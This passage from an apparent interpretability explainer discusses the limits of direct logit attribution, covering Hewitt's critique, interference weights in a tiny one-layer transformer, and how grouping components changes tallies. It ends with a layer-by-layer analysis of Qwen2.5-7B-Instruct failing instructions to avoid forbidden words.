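where 1 is a vector of ones. This is linear in the columns. Now add a vector v to the stream at an earlier layer. We might hope that the result would be H·1 + v, or H·1 plus some simple function of v. But every layer after that point reads a changed stream and may write something different, so the later columns of H change as well. This is the indirect effect that a list of contributions leaves out.

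Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense. Each layer's output replaces the previous one, so the final vector is 1 times the last layer's output plus 0 times all the others. DLA on such a network would be exact, but it would assign the entire score to the last layer, so we would learn almost nothing about how the network computed its output.

The comparison has limits, because every write in a transformer has a weight of 1. An early write can therefore reach the output directly, and DLA measures how much it adds by that route. Hewitt grants that additive updates are interesting and that predictions are log-linear in the final layer, the property DLA's arithmetic relies on. Hewitt also accepts that adding vectors to the residual stream often changes behaviour in useful ways, perhaps because residual connections make functions of that kind easier to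 learn. Hewitt objects to treating the architecture as evidence that a method works, because only experiments can show that.

One part of the argument applies only to models that normalise each layer's output, such as OLMo-2. Hewitt's formula includes this normalisation, so what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream is not a linear function of the neurons' activations.

### Contributions that do the model no good

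A contribution can be exact and still serve no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer at Anthropic with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation, so its logits split into contributions without any frozen scale. It can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN".

Three paths contribute to that prediction, and "E" is not the top-scoring token for any of them. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP layer. "E" has the highest total because its score is fairly high on all three paths. This resembles the additive pattern in factual recall, but some of the contributions are hard to interpret. For example, the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never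 follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues call a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they attribute such weights to lack of space. A table of every token's direct effect on every token's logit has about 16.8 million entries. The model has to produce this table from an embedding and an unembedding that together contain about 2.1 million numbers. It can't set every entry separately, so making some entries useful gives others unhelpful values.

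To find these weights, they measure effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the output probabilities, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. If a weight adds a to the logit of a token with probability p, then

effectiveness = average of ½ a² p(1 − p)

helpfulness = average of log(1 − p(1 − e^(−a))), plus a wherever that token is the correct one

with both averages taken over a large amount of text. Suppose one weight adds 2 to "utions" when that token is wrong and has a probability of 0.01%. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.00009. Another weight adds only 1 to "E" when "E" is correct and has a probability of 50%. Removing that one raises the loss by 0.62. The smaller contribution matters about 7,000 times as much.

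In the trained model, the "utions" weight is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking those weights by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

Turner and colleagues then rewrote the whole model as 331 million weights between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights helped on average, which suggests that the model has far too many helpful weights to interpret one by one.

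A large contribution in a DLA table may therefore be noise that other contributions normally outweigh. It belongs in the table because it is part of the logit. But you can't tell from one prompt whether it helps the model, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. It is unclear how common such noise is in large models, since this model has only 2.9 million parameters and its training loss was still falling when training stopped.

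### How the choice of groups changes the tally

If one head contributes +5, another −4 and the rest of the model +1, the total is 2. The two heads account for 250% and −200% of the total when listed separately, but 50% when grouped, because their contributions add up to +1. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader would infer strong, opposing effects from the first and a modest positive effect from the second.

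Any component can also be divided further. A component's output c equals (c + d) + (−d) for any vector d, so an analyst could split one component into two whose contributions to a logit have opposite signs and are arbitrarily large. Heads and layers are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but the model's computation may not follow their boundaries.

Turner and colleagues found a real case of cancelling inputs in a learned feature that is active on line breaks in code. Position affects this feature both directly and through attention, but the two inputs almost cancel, with a best-fit slope of −0.993, and together they add a roughly constant amount. Position embeddings are still the largest positive direct inputs, which on its own suggests that the feature depends on where a token is in the text. Tokens such as "public" supply input through attention when the text is code,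 and the direct path from the current token blocks the feature on whitespace other than line breaks. These are contributions to a feature's activation, not to a logit, but the same problem can arise in a DLA table.

Interventions can give a reason to group contributions one way rather than another. If a later head mostly subtracts what an earlier one wrote, as in the erasure described above, it makes sense to report the pair's combined contribution as well as the separate ones. In Pythia-2.8b, changing the subject of a factual prompt changes what the subject heads retrieve but has little effect on the relation heads, so it is reasonable to count the two groups separately. The head that favours basketball or soccer in Pythia-6.9b is harder to assign to either group, because it attends to the relation but also uses information about the subject.

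### A tally of failed instructions

These problems affect how to read the tally mentioned earlier from *Semantic Gravity Wells*, where Shailesh Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions in one word without using the obvious answer. The tally covers contributions from the last of the model's 28 layers to the logit of the forbidden word's first token. The prompts are ones where the model would have given that word with at least 80% probability if allowed.

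| Part of layer 27 | Failures (438 prompts) | Successes (465 prompts) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | +12.43 | +9.66 | 2.77 |
| Attention | −0.78 | −1.18 | 0.40 |
| Sum | +11.65 | +8.48 | 3.17 |

The MLP accounts for 87% of the difference between the groups in this layer. No later layer can erase or replace the MLP's output, so one common objection to direct logit attribution doesn't apply here.

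The difference is also large enough to matter. In failures, the forbidden token has an average probability of 86%, or odds of about 6 to 1. Lowering its logit by 3.17 would divide those odds by 24 and reduce the probability to about 20%, close to the 22% that Rana found in successes. This is a rough calculation from averages, and it assumes nothing else differs between the groups.

But the sums don't explain why the model avoids the forbidden word. The MLP layer adds 12.43 to that word's logit when the model fails, but it also adds 8.48 when the model succeeds, so the larger figure alone doesn't show that the layer causes the failure. The model succeeds when another word has a higher logit, and the sums don't include other words' logits.

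Rana found the same problem with attention. The model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also does so in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures.

The MLP's input includes attention's output, so their contributions aren't independent, and it is also too simple to say that the MLP promotes the word while attention enforces the instruction. Without the instruction, the contributions are nearly the same in both groups of prompts. The difference of 2.77 appears only when the instruction is present, so much of the instruction's effect may come through the MLP's own contribution.

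Part of the difference also follows from how Rana formed the groups. A prompt counts as a failure if the model's most likely answer contains the forbidden word, so that word's logit tends to be higher in failures. The grouping doesn't determine which layer or component the difference comes from, so the tally is informative about that.

Rana also patched activations from runs without the instruction into runs with it, at the position where the answer begins. The 250 prompts in this experiment covered all levels of initial probability, so the results may not carry over exactly to the prompts in the table. In successes, patching the residual stream after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and patching it after layer 27 raised it by 0.38. The second increase had to equal the full effect of the instruction, because the output depends only on the stream after the last layer.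 Patching only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. Rana did not patch the MLP outputs.

In failures, restoring the residual stream after layer 24 lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.15. On those prompts, the state at layer 24 already made the word more likely than it would have been without the instruction, three layers before the MLP whose contribution stands out in the table. The layer 27 MLP makes a large direct contribution, but the reason for it may lie in earlier layers. Restoring that MLP's inputs one at a time would help to show which earlier components increase its contribution.
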